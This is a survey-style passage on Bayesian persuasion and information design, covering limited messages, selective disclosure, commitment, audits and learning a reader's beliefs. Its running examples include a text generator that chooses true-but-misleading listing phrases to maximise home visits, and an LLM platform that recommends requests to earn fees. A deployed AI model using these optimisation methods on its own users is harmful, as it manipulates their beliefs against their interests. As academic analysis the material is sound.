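Suppose every home on the market needs one major repair, to the roof, the wiring or the plumbing, and the three are equally likely. A buyer has to book a specialist before visiting. A visit is worth 3 to the buyer with the right specialist and −7 with the wrong one, so the buyer visits only if one repair has a probability of at least 0.7. The seller gets 1 from any visit.

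The buyer has four possible actions, staying away or visiting with one of three specialists, so the seller needs more than the two messages that would be enough for a yes-or-no decision. If the seller merged "roof" and "wiring" into one message, each repair would have a probability of one half and the buyer would stay away.

With three messages, the listing can simply name the repair, and the buyer always visits. With two, they can't both bring visits. Each would have to be right about its own repair at least 70 percent of the time, so the two repairs would have to account for at least 70 percent of homes, and any two account for only 67 percent. That leaves one message to do the persuading, and the ceiling on acceptance gives

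V(2) = (1/3) ÷ 0.7 ≈ 0.476.

The seller reaches 48 percent by writing "roof" for every home that needs a roof and for 3 in 14 of the homes that don't, and "other" for the rest. The limit also hurts the buyer, who gains nothing on average instead of 3 per visit.

The third message adds 0.524, which is 110 percent of V(2) and well within the 200 percent that the bound allows. A buyer who had to be certain before visiting would visit a third of the homes with two messages and all of them with three, an increase of exactly 200 percent. Although the bound on the percentage gain shrinks as messages are added, the absolute gain can grow. Here the second message added 0.476 and the third added more, because it removed "other", the only label that brought no visits.

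These numbers depend heavily on the threshold. If the buyer were willing to visit at a probability of only 0.66, two labels would be enough to get every home visited. The seller could write "roof" for the roof homes and half of the plumbing homes, and "wiring" for the rest, and each label would be right two-thirds of the time. A designer with a template that allows few labels may gain more from a good estimate of the threshold than from another label.

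### How hard it is to use a few messages well

Without a cap, the linear program finds the best scheme in polynomial time if the states can be listed. Dughmi, Kempe and Qiang (2016), in *Persuasion with Limited Communication*, prove that with a cap, it is NP-hard in general to find a scheme that guarantees any fixed fraction of the best payoff, even when the states are listed. The hard part is deciding which states to group together.

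They also study a marketplace that knows how much each buyer would pay and tells the seller something about those values before the seller sets a price. In their example, out of every twelve buyers, two value an item at 1, one at 2, two at 3 and seven at 4. A seller who learns nothing charges 4, and five of the twelve don't buy. Two messages are enough to fix this. One covers all the buyers at 1 and 2 and one of the seven at 4, and the other covers everyone else. The seller can then do no better than to charge the first group 1 and the second group 3, and at those prices everyone buys.

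How much the sender loses by using few messages depends a great deal on its goal. If there are n possible valuations, a marketplace can generally come close to the greatest total benefit to buyer and seller with a number of messages proportional to log n. If its goal is only to maximize the seller's revenue, it may need a number proportional to n to get even a fixed fraction of the maximum.

Stronger results hold for symmetric problems, where the options look alike to the reader beforehand, such as ten homes in random order. *Algorithms for Persuasion with Limited Communication* (Gradwohl, Hahn et al., 2020) gives a polynomial-time method for many common cases of these problems and shows that a sender limited to k messages instead of n keeps at least k/n of the payoff. With five messages for ten homes, the sender keeps at least half, whereas the general bound guarantees only 22 percent.

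*Coarse Information Design* (Lyu, Suen and Zhang, 2023) covers ratings of a state that varies continuously, such as energy efficiency. The sender has a convex payoff and would reveal everything if there were enough messages. With fewer messages, the best categories are intervals. Each cutoff is the average state between the mean values of the two neighbouring categories, weighted by the curvature of the sender's payoff. If the state is uniformly distributed and the payoff is quadratic, the intervals have equal width, and k of them capture 1 − 1/k² of the gain from full disclosure, which is 75 percent for two grades and 96 percent for five.

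### Limits on length and on attention

A limit on length is different from a limit on the number of messages. A listing with room for three of thirty yes-or-no facts can still take more than 32,000 forms, so the bound on extra messages barely applies to a length limit.

Le Treust and Tomala (2017), in *Persuasion with limited communication capacity*, measure length in bits. In their example, a firm presents many projects to investors, half of them good. The investors gain 1 from a good project and lose 7 on a bad one, so they approve a project only if it is good with a probability of at least 7/8. With one yes-or-no message per project, the firm can get 57 percent approved. Suppose it has only half as many messages as projects:

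- If it discusses half the projects and ignores the rest, it gets 29 percent approved.
- If it uses one message for each pair, it gets 33 percent. It recommends both projects if both are good, recommends both with probability 1/6 if only one is, and otherwise recommends neither.
- If it encodes a very large number of projects together, it can approach 52 percent.

So halving the length need not reduce the sender's payoff much, but the last method relies on investors who can decode a message about hundreds of projects at once. Ordinary prose, by contrast, has plenty of capacity, but readers can't use most of it. A hundred words from a vocabulary of 1,000 can carry about 1,000 bits, far more than thirty yes-or-no attributes require.

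Other work limits the number of facts instead of the number of bits. In the laboratory experiment reported in *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026), senders saw up to 50 pieces of evidence and could show a receiver at most one or three. They could not commit to a rule or fabricate evidence. As the amount of available evidence grew, senders showed more favourable evidence and receivers became more sceptical, as the theory predicts, but the receivers were still too optimistic.

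*Selected Facts* (Antić and Chakraborty, 2024) studies a sender who commits to a rule but must reveal exactly k of a proposal's n attributes. A larger k restricts the sender, because k = 0 is ordinary persuasion. A reader who can set the format does best by naming the k attributes in advance. In Guo and Spiess's housing test, a fixed list did worse than choosing features for each home, but there the sender and the reader wanted the same thing. A fixed template is more useful to readers when the writer is biased.

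Attention is a third constraint. In Dall'Ara (2024), *Persuading an inattentive and privately informed receiver*, the reader knows the disclosure rule and, before seeing the message, decides how much effort to put into reading it. More effort makes the reader more likely to take the message in. The seller's optimal rule in the four-home example would fail with such a reader, because a buyer who gains nothing from the listing would skip it if reading took any effort. The seller would have to use the phrase for fewer of the worst homes to make the listing worth reading. Dall'Ara finds the same tendency in a model where the sender reveals low states and pools high ones. In that model, the sender reveals more when attention takes a little effort than when it takes none.

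More detail can also be harmful when reading takes effort. In *Designing Disclosure for an Inattentive Audience*, Bloedel summarises joint work with Ilya Segal in which the reader chooses which parts of the information to study. A retailer that shares its customers' interests should give a plain recommendation in clear-cut cases and full detail in the others, so that customers save their attention for the cases that need it. A retailer that only wants revenue may do best by adding detail that distracts customers.

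### Choosing the number of categories

A designer should start by counting the reader's actions. If the reader only decides whether to visit one home, and every visit counts as the same action, two content categories are enough for the sender to get the best possible payoff.

When the reader has several actions, as with the repairs, Aybas and Turkel give an exact rule. If the probabilities of the k most common kinds add up to at least the reader's threshold T, the sender can persuade the reader every time with k labels. Otherwise, the sender succeeds with a probability equal to the total for the k − 1 most common kinds, divided by T. Suppose there are six possible repairs, with probabilities of 0.30, 0.20, 0.15, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.10, and the buyer needs to be 80 percent sure.

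| Labels | Share of homes visited | Gain from the last label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | – |
| 2 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| 3 | 0.625 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.375 |
| 5 or 6 | 1 | 0 |

With four labels, the seller names the four most common repairs and spreads the two rarest across those labels in proportion to how common each named repair is, so each label is right 80 percent of the time. A fifth label would make the listings more accurate but wouldn't bring more visits.

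A designer who adds labels one at a time, stopping when the next isn't worth the effort, can stop too early. Suppose each label takes effort worth 0.3 visits to define and maintain. The third label isn't worth adding by itself, but the third and fourth together add 0.625 visits for effort worth 0.6. The designer should therefore also check the number of labels at which "other" disappears.

A designer who wants to inform readers, whatever they have to decide, has no such stopping point. In *Bins*, Whitmeyer (2026) looks for k-message summaries for which no other k-message summary is at least as useful for every decision and more useful for some. When the possible beliefs vary continuously, these summaries are always hierarchies, which make broad distinctions first and then finer ones within the resulting groups. A listing site might separate homes on quiet streets from those on noisy ones,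 then divide only the quiet group by whether the homes are renovated. Adding a category always allows an improvement for some decision, so the number of categories depends on how many labels readers can learn and the site can apply consistently.

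## Texts that may only state facts, and rules the reader cannot check

In the listing example, the seller gets 0.875 visits per home only because the seller must follow a rule and the buyer knows that rule. People who read listings online usually have reason to doubt both conditions. Without this commitment, how much the seller can persuade the buyer depends largely on whether the listing may contain false statements.

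### The same four homes without a rule

Suppose the seller sees the home first and can then write anything, true or false. A visit is worth 1 to the seller whatever the home is like, so sellers of all four kinds of home choose a text that brings the most visits, and all texts in use bring visits equally often. A buyer who visited every home would lose 0.25 on average, so visiting must lose on average after at least one of these texts. Buyers don't visit after reading that text, and since the others bring no more visits than it does, nobody visits at all.

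Suppose the seller may leave facts out but can't state false ones. The seller of a quiet home can report both attributes, and a buyer who reads them will visit, so the listings bring at least 0.4 visits per home. They bring exactly that many if buyers assume the worst about anything a listing omits. But buyers may instead visit when a listing says only "quiet street or recent renovation". This phrase is true of every home except the worst kind, and using it brings 0.7 visits per home, as before.

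No figure between or above these two is possible. A text that is true of the worst homes cannot bring visits. If it did, all their sellers would use it, and those homes' total of −0.6 would outweigh the quiet homes' +0.5. A noisy, renovated home gets a visit if and only if it shares a text with enough quiet homes.

| What the seller can do | Visits per home | Buyer's expected gain |
|---|---|---|
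| Write anything, with no rule | 0 | 0 |
| State only facts, to buyers who assume the worst | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| State only facts, to buyers who accept the broad phrase | 0.7 | 0.35 |
| Commit to a rule that buyers know | 0.875 | 0 |

The last row doesn't require any false statements. The seller could commit to writing "noisy street, not renovated" for 42 percent of the worst homes and mentioning neither attribute for all the others. A buyer who knows this rule breaks even by visiting when the listing mentions neither, so the seller still gets 0.875. The drop to 0.7 therefore comes from the lack of commitment, because no seller would volunteer the damaging facts after seeing that the home is bad.

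Whether the seller gets 0.4 or 0.7 depends on how buyers interpret an omission. Both outcomes are equilibria, because neither side would gain by changing its behaviour alone. Gieczewski and Titova (2026), in *Coalition-Proof Disclosure*, argue that some sceptical interpretations are implausible. In their example, an incumbent politician knows which of two challengers would suit a voter better, and can prove it or stay silent. The voter would rather keep the incumbent than guess. If the voter treats silence as near-proof that the left-wing challenger is better, the incumbent loses with or without disclosing. But the incumbent has the same reason to stay silent whichever challenger is better, so silence shouldn't count as evidence for either.

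They propose discarding an equilibrium if some group of senders could announce a joint change of message and all gain once the reader interprets it correctly. That test rules out the voter's suspicion but not the home buyer's, because sellers of noisy, renovated homes would need sellers of quiet homes to join them, and those sellers already get visits and so would not gain.

### Unraveling

The buyer who assumes the worst follows an argument that Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom published separately in 1981. Suppose homes are worth $100,000, $200,000 or $300,000 with equal probability, sellers can prove the value, and a buyer offers the home's average value given the listing. If every seller stays silent, the offer is $200,000, so sellers of $300,000 homes prove their value. The average among the remaining homes then falls to $150,000, so sellers of $200,000 homes prove theirs too. Only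 the $100,000 homes are left, so the buyer can infer that a home listed without proof is worth $100,000. Economists call this process unraveling.

Titova and Zhang (2025), in *Persuasion with Verifiable Information*, point out that the argument needs a reader with many possible responses. The buyer above pays a little more for each improvement in the home. If the buyer only decides whether to visit, sellers of the best homes gain nothing by distinguishing them from the second best, so they may as well use the same phrase as the sellers of those homes.

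Unraveling also stops if the reader can't tell whether the sender has anything to disclose, as Ronald Dye showed in 1985. Suppose half the sellers have no proof of their home's value and can't show that they lack it. Sellers who could prove their home is worth $100,000 can now stay silent and be mistaken for sellers without proof. Buyers offer silent sellers $175,000, so sellers who can prove a higher value still do, but silence no longer reveals that a home is worth only $100,000. This case probably fits generated listings well, because a reader rarely knows which fields the database contains.

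The argument also assumes that sellers can show everything they know. Milgrom found that sellers who can show only some of their evidence show the most favourable items.

### When true statements can replace commitment

Titova and Zhang work out when a truthful sender who cannot commit to a rule does as well as one who can. There must be an optimal rule under which the reader's action depends only on the state, not on chance. In every state, that rule must also give the sender at least as much as proving the facts would.

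The seller's best rule in the listing example requires a coin toss. It brings visits to 58 percent of the worst homes, and sellers of the other 42 percent would want the same treatment. For yes-or-no decisions, the proof in Titova and Zhang shows that giving up the coin toss lowers the chance of a yes by less than the probability of the one state the toss applies to. Here the chance of a visit falls from 0.875 to 0.7, a loss of 0.175, or 58 percent of 0.3. In a detailed database where no combination of attributes describes more than 1 percent of homes, the loss would be under one percentage point.

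If quality varies continuously, the gap disappears. In the earlier example with quality spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best rule used one phrase for every home above 0.5. "Quality above 0.5" is true of those homes, so the seller can get the same visits without commitment.

A seller could also replace the coin toss with a fact about the home. Titova and Zhang show that the sender does not need coin tosses if each state comes with random labels that the sender can make true statements about. Suppose an independent registry gave every home a random number from 1 to 100. The statement "on a quiet street, recently renovated or numbered 58 or below" would be true of all the better homes and 58 percent of the worst ones. It would bring 0.874 visits, but it would look very odd in a listing.

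The requirement about proving the facts matters when the reader has more than two actions. Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, give an example in which the sender gets 0, 2 or 3 depending on the reader's action. The reader chooses the action worth 2 to the sender if the probability of a good state is at least 1/3, and the one worth 3 if it is at least 2/3. Suppose one home in five is good. A seller who can commit describes the good homes and some of the bad ones identically, so that readers think each of these homes has exactly a 1/3 chance of being good, and gets 1.2 on average. Without commitment, a seller with a good home would rather prove that it is good and get 3. Bad homes then earn 0, and the average falls to 0.6.

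These comparisons use the equilibrium that is best for the sender. No matter how detailed the data is, there is also an equilibrium in which readers assume the worst and sellers disclose everything.

### Evidence the reader never sees

So far the seller has known the facts from the start, but a sender who has to gather evidence can also decide what to look for. In Arieli and Stewart (2026), *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment*, the sender runs a random number of tests in private and shows the reader any subset of the results. The reader doesn't know how many tests there were. The paper proves that the sender can still get the full commitment payoff in some equilibrium if at least one test is always possible and the reader has a response bad enough to deter the sender from deviating. Such a response always exists if the sender cares only about what the reader does.

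In their example, a product is good with probability 1/2 and a buyer adopts it if they think that probability is at least 3/4. With commitment, the company could get the buyer to adopt two-thirds of the time. Suppose the company can run one test with probability 1/2, two with probability 1/4, three with probability 1/8, and so on. It chooses a test that good products always pass and bad ones pass 20 percent of the time, repeats it as often as possible, and shows the buyer a pass if it gets one. A third of bad products pass at least once, so a buyer who understands this strategy and sees a pass puts the probability of a good product at exactly 3/4. A buyer who took the result at face value would put it at 83 percent. The company has to use a stricter test than it would with commitment to offset the buyer's suspicion.

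Dai and colleagues reach a conclusion less favourable to the sender in a related model, where the sender commits publicly to one test but may run more in secret. If the reader knows how many extra tests are possible, the sender can run that many uninformative ones and disclose them all, which proves that it is hiding no results. If the reader is uncertain enough about the number, and the sender could gain by looking for more evidence after the optimal test, the sender can't get the commitment payoff.

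The three-action example has this problem, because a seller facing a belief of 1/3 would secretly look for proof that the home is good. Yes-or-no decisions don't have it, because after the optimal test the reader either accepts already or is certain that the state is bad. The main theorem of Arieli and Stewart covers the three-action case, but only because it lets the reader hold any belief after an unexpected disclosure, even the belief that a home is bad after the seller has proved it good. When they require beliefs to fit the evidence, they need an extra condition. For a sender who cares only about the reader's action, this condition is equivalent to the one in Dai and colleagues.

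A generator that illustrates a product page with a single customer review selects among true statements in a different way. *Communicating with Anecdotes* (Haghtalab, Immorlica et al., 2022) models each anecdote as the truth plus random noise. The sender wants the reader's action to match the truth plus a fixed shift in one direction. A sender who has many anecdotes and can't commit to a selection rule in advance picks one close to the highest or the lowest, even if the shift is small and another anecdote is almost exactly true. The reader knows about the shift and corrects for it, so the sender doesn't move the reader's belief on average, but the belief is less accurate, which hurts both. A sender who can commit generally picks the most representative anecdote.

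The loss of accuracy can be large. If the noise follows a Laplace distribution, which has fatter tails than the normal distribution, the highest of a hundred anecdotes has a variance only about 18 percent lower than one drawn at random. Haghtalab and colleagues show that with fat tails, a reader may do better with a like-minded sender who has only a few anecdotes than with an expert who has many but has different goals.

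### What could bind a deployed generator

Publishing the prompt is the easiest form of commitment. It shows readers what the operator asked for, but not how often each phrase appears for each kind of home. To find that out, someone would have to run the system on many test records with the same model and sampling settings. Readers would also need to know that the listing they are reading came from that prompt and that nobody edited it.

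Freezing the model and the prompt prevents drift, but the operator can still choose among drafts. In the earlier example, the generator wrote "quiet street" for 30 percent of the homes on busy streets, and the phrase was 75 percent reliable. If the brokerage generates ten drafts per home and posts one with the phrase whenever it can, the phrase will appear for 97 percent of the busy-street homes and its reliability will fall to 51 percent, even though the model hasn't changed. A useful commitment therefore has to cover the whole process that produces the published text.

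Readers might also learn the rule from experience. In Probine, Karabag and Topcu (2025), *Designing Inferable Signaling Schemes for Bayesian Persuasion*, the reader counts how often each message has gone with each state, acts on those counts, and sees the true state after every round. They prove that the sender's loss, compared with a reader who knows the rule, after k rounds is at most

Σ √(p(s)/k) × ν(s)/d(s), summing over all messages s.

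Here p(s) is how often message s is sent overall, ν(s) measures how uncertain the state remains after it, and d(s) is the distance from the reader's posterior to the nearest belief at which the reader would be indifferent. The sender's payoffs lie between 0 and 1. A rule with fewer messages and clearer advice is easier to learn.

Optimal rules tend to leave the reader exactly indifferent, so d(s) is zero and the bound gives no guarantee. For example, if the adviser recommends half of the weak students, an employer who relies on counts will find after 100 students that slightly more or slightly fewer than half of the recommended ones were strong. The employer will then hire on a recommendation only about half the time, and the adviser's payoff will be about 0.35 instead of 0.67. If the adviser recommends only a quarter of the weak students, two-thirds of the recommended students are strong.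 After 100 students, the employer almost always follows the recommendations, and the adviser gets nearly 0.5.

Probine and colleagues assume that the sender follows one rule throughout and that the reader always learns the truth. But home buyers learn the truth only about the homes they visit, and few visit as many as a hundred.

An audit could give readers that experience second-hand, but auditing a random rule takes a lot of data. If the seller's phrase appears on one of the worst homes, it may be a breach or one of the 58 percent that the rule permits. If the true rate has risen to 65 percent, buyers would do better not to visit. With a standard 5 percent significance test, an auditor would need the records of roughly 400 of the worst homes to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that increase.

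Zhang and Li (2026), in *Certified Learning and Equilibrium Implementation under Opaque Partial Commitment*, study something close to an audit, in which a rule binds the sender only some of the time and the reader never sees when. They show that recommendations the sender dislikes can occur no more often than the rule binds. In the listing example, the optimal rule advises against a visit to 42 percent of the worst homes, so a rule that binds 42 percent of the time is enough to achieve the full 0.875. If it binds less than a third of the time, the seller recommends more than two-thirds of the noisy homes, and the losses from these exceed the +0.5 from the quiet ones, so nobody visits.

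In Zhang and Li's model the reader doesn't know the rule either, but a trusted certifier publishes a sample of past recommendations and the true states. If following the advice looks worthwhile given the sample, following it is an equilibrium. A large enough sample will probably pass this test if the rule leaves the reader some margin, which again counts against rules that leave none. The result assumes that the sender can't influence the sample, that the system doesn't change afterwards, and that the reader knows a finite list of possible systems. Zhang and Li also take the rule as given, so they don't explain why a sender would adopt it.

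Reputation may substitute for a certifier. Arieli and Stewart cite work by Best and Quigley and by Mathevet, Pearce and Stacchetti in which, under some conditions, a sender who cares about its reputation gets at least close to the commitment payoff even with cheap talk. The sender has to value future readers, and those readers need some record of how past messages compared with the facts. Someone who buys a home once a decade won't have such a record unless somebody else keeps it.

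A contract can change what the seller wants to write. In Geffner (2026), *Sender-Receiver Games with Payment Commitments*, the players promise payments that depend on the state and on what the reader does, and they make these promises before the state is drawn. If the seller has to pay a penalty of more than 1 whenever someone visits one of the worst homes, the seller has no reason to recommend those homes and gets 0.7 visits, even though nothing else prevents false statements.

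The seller can reach 0.875 by publicly committing to a lottery over two contracts. For each home, the contract contains the penalty with probability 0.42 and omits it with probability 0.58, and only the seller sees which one applies. The seller then recommends the worst homes exactly when there is no penalty, and never has to pay. Geffner proves that such private lotteries always let the sender reach the value of ordinary persuasion if the promised payments go to a third party rather than the reader. Finding the best single contract without a lottery is NP-hard, even with two actions.

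The approach assumes that someone can verify the state afterwards and enforce the payments, and it sets no limit on what a player can promise. A marketplace that charges brokers for misleading listings could approximate this arrangement, at least for attributes as easy to check as a renovation.

### How people behave in the laboratory

Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2019), in *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, tested commitment with 384 students at New York University. The game uses the same numbers as the recommendation letter example. An urn holds two blue balls and one red one, the sender earns $2 if the receiver guesses red, and the receiver earns $2 for a correct guess. The sender publicly chooses a rule before the computer draws a ball. That rule produces the message with a probability of 20, 80 or 100 percent, depending on the session. Otherwise the sender sees the ball and can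 secretly change the rule. In half the sessions senders could send any message, and in the other half they could only name the true colour or send a blank message.

The measure of informativeness is the correlation between the ball's colour and the guess of an ideal Bayesian receiver. It is 1 if the messages reveal everything and 0 if they are useless.

| Chance that the rule binds | True statements only: predicted | True statements only: observed | Any statement: predicted | Any statement: observed |
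|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.00 |
| 80% | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.34 |

As predicted, commitment made senders who could lie more informative and senders who couldn't lie less informative, but the second effect was only about a quarter of the predicted size. Under full commitment, messages were more than twice as informative with the ban on false statements as without it. There should have been no difference, because a sender can use the blank message as a recommendation. Fréchette and colleagues attribute much of the gap to "commitment blindness", meaning that some senders choose their rule as if they had no power to commit. If truthful human writers rarely use silence as strategically as is optimal in theory, a generator that computes its rule could conceal more than readers are used to.

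Farina and colleagues ran a selective-disclosure experiment with 414 participants, in which senders could neither commit nor lie. An urn was either red or yellow, with equal probability. The sender saw its colour and some balls drawn from it, and could show the receiver some of those balls, up to a limit of one or three. Each ball carried a letter from A to D. Balls marked A made up 45 percent of the red urn and 10 percent of the yellow one, and balls marked D made up 10 percent of the red urn and 45 percent of the yellow one. The sender earned more when the receiver thought the red urn was more likely.

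When the sender had only one ball, receivers who saw an A put the probability of red at 0.82 on average, which is exactly what Bayes' rule gives. When the sender could choose from 50 balls, the average fell only to 0.64. Almost any sender can find an A among 50 balls, so if senders always showed their best ball, the correct probability would be about 0.5. Some senders did not, and the regressions in Farina and colleagues give a best guess of about 0.55 based on how senders behaved. The receivers' average was therefore about nine percentage points too high.

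Forcing senders to show more would not have helped much. Senders with no spare balls showed about two-thirds of what they could, but those with 10 or 50 balls to choose from showed at least 95 percent, because they could fill the available space with favourable ones. *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning*, another laboratory study, found that senders revealed more unfavourable information when they could disclose two attributes instead of one, but receivers did not become more sceptical about what was still missing.

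Farina and colleagues also found a minority of senders who seemed reluctant to mislead. When the urn was yellow, they often showed poor balls although they had better ones. With 50 balls and room to show three, they made up 17 percent of senders and earned about 51 points a round, against 65 for senders who showed their best evidence. Partly because of them, messages in that treatment had an informativeness of 0.39 instead of the predicted 0.22. A generator that selects facts purely to bring in visits would behave like the senders who showed their best evidence. Readers who trust its listings as much as a person's would therefore probably be even more overoptimistic than these receivers were.

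## Estimating what the reader believes and choosing the framing

The calculations so far assume that the reader's prior matches the true frequencies. A brokerage can count the noisy, unrenovated homes in its database, but buyers have only a rough impression of how common they are. Suppose buyers in the listing example are slightly too pessimistic, putting a probability of 0.18 on the best of the four kinds of home and 0.32 on the worst, when the true shares are 0.2 and 0.3. A buyer who reads "quiet street or recent renovation" now counts 0.36 + 0.10 − 0.15 = +0.31 for the three better kinds and 0.58 × −0.64 = −0.37 for the worst. The total is negative, so the previously optimal rule brings no visits.

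A more cautious seller might use the phrase for only 40 percent of the worst homes. The buyer's total is then 0.31 − 0.26 = +0.05, and the listings bring 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.82 visits per home. The table shows the visits for other beliefs.

| Buyer's belief in the best and worst kinds | Phrase for 58% of the worst homes | Phrase for 40% of the worst homes | Best rule for that belief |
|---|---|---|---|
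| 0.16 and 0.34 | 0 | 0 | 0.819 |
| 0.18 and 0.32 | 0 | 0.82 | 0.845 |
| 0.20 and 0.30 | 0.875 | 0.82 | 0.875 |
| 0.22 and 0.28 | 0.875 | 0.82 | 0.909 |

The last column changes only gradually, so a seller who knows that buyers are pessimistic loses few visits. Overestimating their optimism can do much more harm than underestimating it. A seller who uses the 58 percent rule misses 0.034 visits if buyers are a little more optimistic than expected, but loses every visit if they are a little less optimistic.

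A mistaken prior can also change the order in which the seller should add the noisy homes, because the probabilities no longer cancel. The seller's expected visits depend on how common each kind of home really is, while the buyer's expected losses depend on how common the buyer believes it is. The seller should therefore favour bad homes that buyers think are rarer than they are.

### Learning a belief from what the reader does

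*Learning to Design Information* (Li and Lin, 2025) studies a sender who deals with the same reader many times and doesn't know the reader's prior. The paper's example is a platform that gives businesses access to language models and charges by the token. For each request, the platform has an internal estimate of whether the model will succeed, and it can recommend going ahead or admit that the answer will probably be unreliable. The platform always prefers that the user go ahead, because it gets paid whether or not the answer works, but the user only wants to pay for answers that work.

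Suppose a user who follows a recommendation gains 1 if the platform has high confidence in the request and loses 1 if it has low confidence. The platform recommends every high-confidence request and a share q of the others. A user who believes a proportion p of requests are high-confidence will follow the recommendation if p is at least q(1 − p), which means the odds p/(1 − p) are at least q. The platform can therefore learn from each response whether the user's odds are at least q or below it.

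The platform can therefore find the odds by binary search, which halves the possible range with each response. If p is 0.4, the odds are about 0.67, so the user goes ahead when q is 0.5, stops when it is 0.75 and goes ahead when it is 0.625. These three responses show that p lies between 0.385 and 0.429. Ten responses narrow the odds to a range of about 0.001.

With more than two states, the platform tests two at a time by sending a particular message only in those two. It then rebuilds the whole prior from the ratios between the states' prior probabilities. The number of ratios grows with the number of states, so this would be feasible for four kinds of home but not for every combination of thirty attributes.

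A user who expects to come back may refuse a recommendation worth following in order to seem more sceptical than they are and get more accurate recommendations later. Li and Lin's algorithm reduces this incentive by delaying its use of the user's responses. It records only the first response to each test message, then keeps the same rule for m more periods and ignores what the user does during them.

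If the user values a payoff one period later at a fraction γ of the same payoff now, the most the user can gain from misleading the platform is

γ^(m+1) ÷ (1 − γ),

with payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1. For γ = 0.9, this is about 0.05 after a delay of 50 periods and 0.0002 after a delay of 100. A user who is nearly indifferent may still find it worthwhile to mislead the platform. But such a user's odds are close to the value being tested, so the mistake shifts the estimate only slightly.

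The estimate always contains some error, and the rule that is optimal for it could fail completely, as in the listing example. Li and Lin therefore adjust the rule by moving the belief after each recommendation slightly towards a belief at which the recommended action is clearly best. The adjusted beliefs no longer average to the prior, so the sender occasionally reveals the state outright to correct the average.

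For the listing, the same idea means using the phrase for fewer of the worst homes. If the estimated probabilities could be wrong by 0.02 in either direction, using it for 48 percent of those homes is safe, and the seller loses only 0.03 visits. The general guarantee is much weaker. With the listing's payoffs and no state less likely than 0.18, it allows a loss of up to 370 times the total error in the estimated probabilities, which makes it useless unless that error is tiny.

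Over T interactions, the platform's total shortfall, compared with knowing the user's belief from the start, grows no faster than (log T)². Going from a thousand interactions to a million multiplies this bound by four, so the bound on the average shortfall per interaction falls by a factor of 250. Methods that estimate the prior by counting how often each state occurs have a total shortfall of at least order √T, which grows about 32-fold over the same range. Counting also wouldn't work here because the user's belief may differ from the true frequencies.

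The bound depends on the user being impatient. Li and Lin prove that if the user cares as much about the distant future as about the present, the shortfall grows in proportion to T under any algorithm. They also assume that the user's prior stays fixed and that the platform announces every test rule. A user who doesn't know that q has changed from 0.5 to 0.75 will respond to the old rule, and the search will go wrong. This is a serious obstacle for text generators because their readers rarely know any of the rules.

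A sender facing a patient reader can also earn more than it would by repeating the best one-period rule. In one of Li and Lin's examples, repeating that rule gives the sender a payoff of 0.7 per period. With two periods and a fully patient reader, the sender can average 0.775 by always recommending its favourite action in the first period and giving much more accurate advice in the second. The reader follows the first recommendation because the sender will otherwise reveal nothing in the second period. A variant of their algorithm learns the reader's belief and approaches this higher payoff at the same rate.

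### Testing from the safe side

*Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver* studies a sender who knows the prior but not how strongly the reader responds to messages. The reader's belief moves only a fraction α of the way from the prior to the Bayesian posterior. Testing too cautiously and testing too boldly lead to different losses, and the paper's method uses this difference to learn faster than binary search, which doesn't account for it.

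In the paper's example, the favourable state has a prior probability of 0.25, the reader acts at a belief of 0.6, and α is 0.7. The message has to justify a Bayesian posterior of 0.75, because 70 percent of the way from 0.25 to 0.75 is 0.6. The sender can then persuade the reader 0.25 ÷ 0.75, or 33 percent, of the time. A sender who thinks α is 0.6 uses a more convincing message than necessary and succeeds 30 percent of the time, while one who thinks α is 0.8 never succeeds because the message is too weak to make the reader act.

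The proposed algorithm starts with a very convincing message and weakens it in small steps until the reader first refuses. It then returns to the last message that worked and continues with much smaller steps, squaring the step size after each refusal. The reader refuses at most once for each step size, and successful tests near the true value add little to the total shortfall. That shortfall grows no faster than log log T, and the paper proves that no algorithm can improve on that rate. Between a thousand and a million interactions, log log T rises by only about a third, while the log T bound for binary search doubles. Unlike Li and Lin's user, however, this reader never tries to influence later messages.

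Learning is much slower if the reader also has other sources. Vurankaya and Topcu (2026), in *Learning to Persuade Privately Informed Receivers*, give the example of a marketing platform whose customers check a review site that the platform can't see. The same message may succeed one day and fail the next, so the platform learns little from a single refusal.

Their algorithm repeats each message and records how often customers refuse it in each state. As the message becomes more convincing, the refusal rate drops each time the message becomes strong enough to outweigh another possible review, and stays flat in between. The position of each drop shows how unfavourable that review is, and its size shows how often the review appears in that state. Apart from logarithmic factors, the total shortfall over T interactions can grow as fast as T^(3/4). A thousand times more interactions would then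 reduce the average shortfall by less than a factor of six. Computing the final rule also takes exponential time.

### Asking a simulated reader first

Experiments on real readers use up visits. In *Algorithmic Persuasion Through Simulation* (Harris, Immorlica and colleagues, 2023), the sender can ask a simulation of the reader up to K questions before committing to a disclosure rule. In each question, the sender describes a rule and a message and asks whether the reader would act. The simulator could be a focus group, an experiment on a few users or a machine-learning model.

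They assume that the reader chooses between two actions and that reader types can be ranked from most sceptical to most optimistic. Every answer then shows whether the reader is above or below some point in the ranking. Their example has five types, and the reader acts if the favourable state is at least 50% likely.

| Reader's belief before the message | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
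| Share of readers | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.39 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

A sender who can't tell the types apart has to choose how sceptical a reader to aim for. A more convincing message persuades more types, but the sender can use it less often. The best choice is to aim for readers with a belief of 0.2, which persuades 40 percent of readers on average. Asking one question that separates the three most optimistic types from the other two raises this to 48 percent. Asking two questions raises it to 56 percent, almost exactly what the sender would get by knowing the type.

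The sender has to plan the questions together, because the one that helps most by itself may be a poor first question. With four types and two questions, the sender should always begin by separating the top two types from the bottom two, since the second question can then identify the type. In general, K yes-or-no answers can distinguish up to 2^K groups. Harris and colleagues first find the best dividing points between these groups and then use binary search to decide which dividing point to ask about next. Their algorithm comes within any chosen ε of the best payoff, in time polynomial in 1/ε. If the questions can divide the types in more general ways, the problem is NP-hard.

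The simulator in this model correctly predicts how the particular reader would respond, taking into account anything the reader has learned privately. A language model told to act as a typical home buyer can't do that. It might help estimate the mix of reader types, but it can't identify which type is reading the listing, and the gains in the example come from knowing the type. The method also depends on how closely simulated readers match real ones.

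### Changing the belief with a slogan

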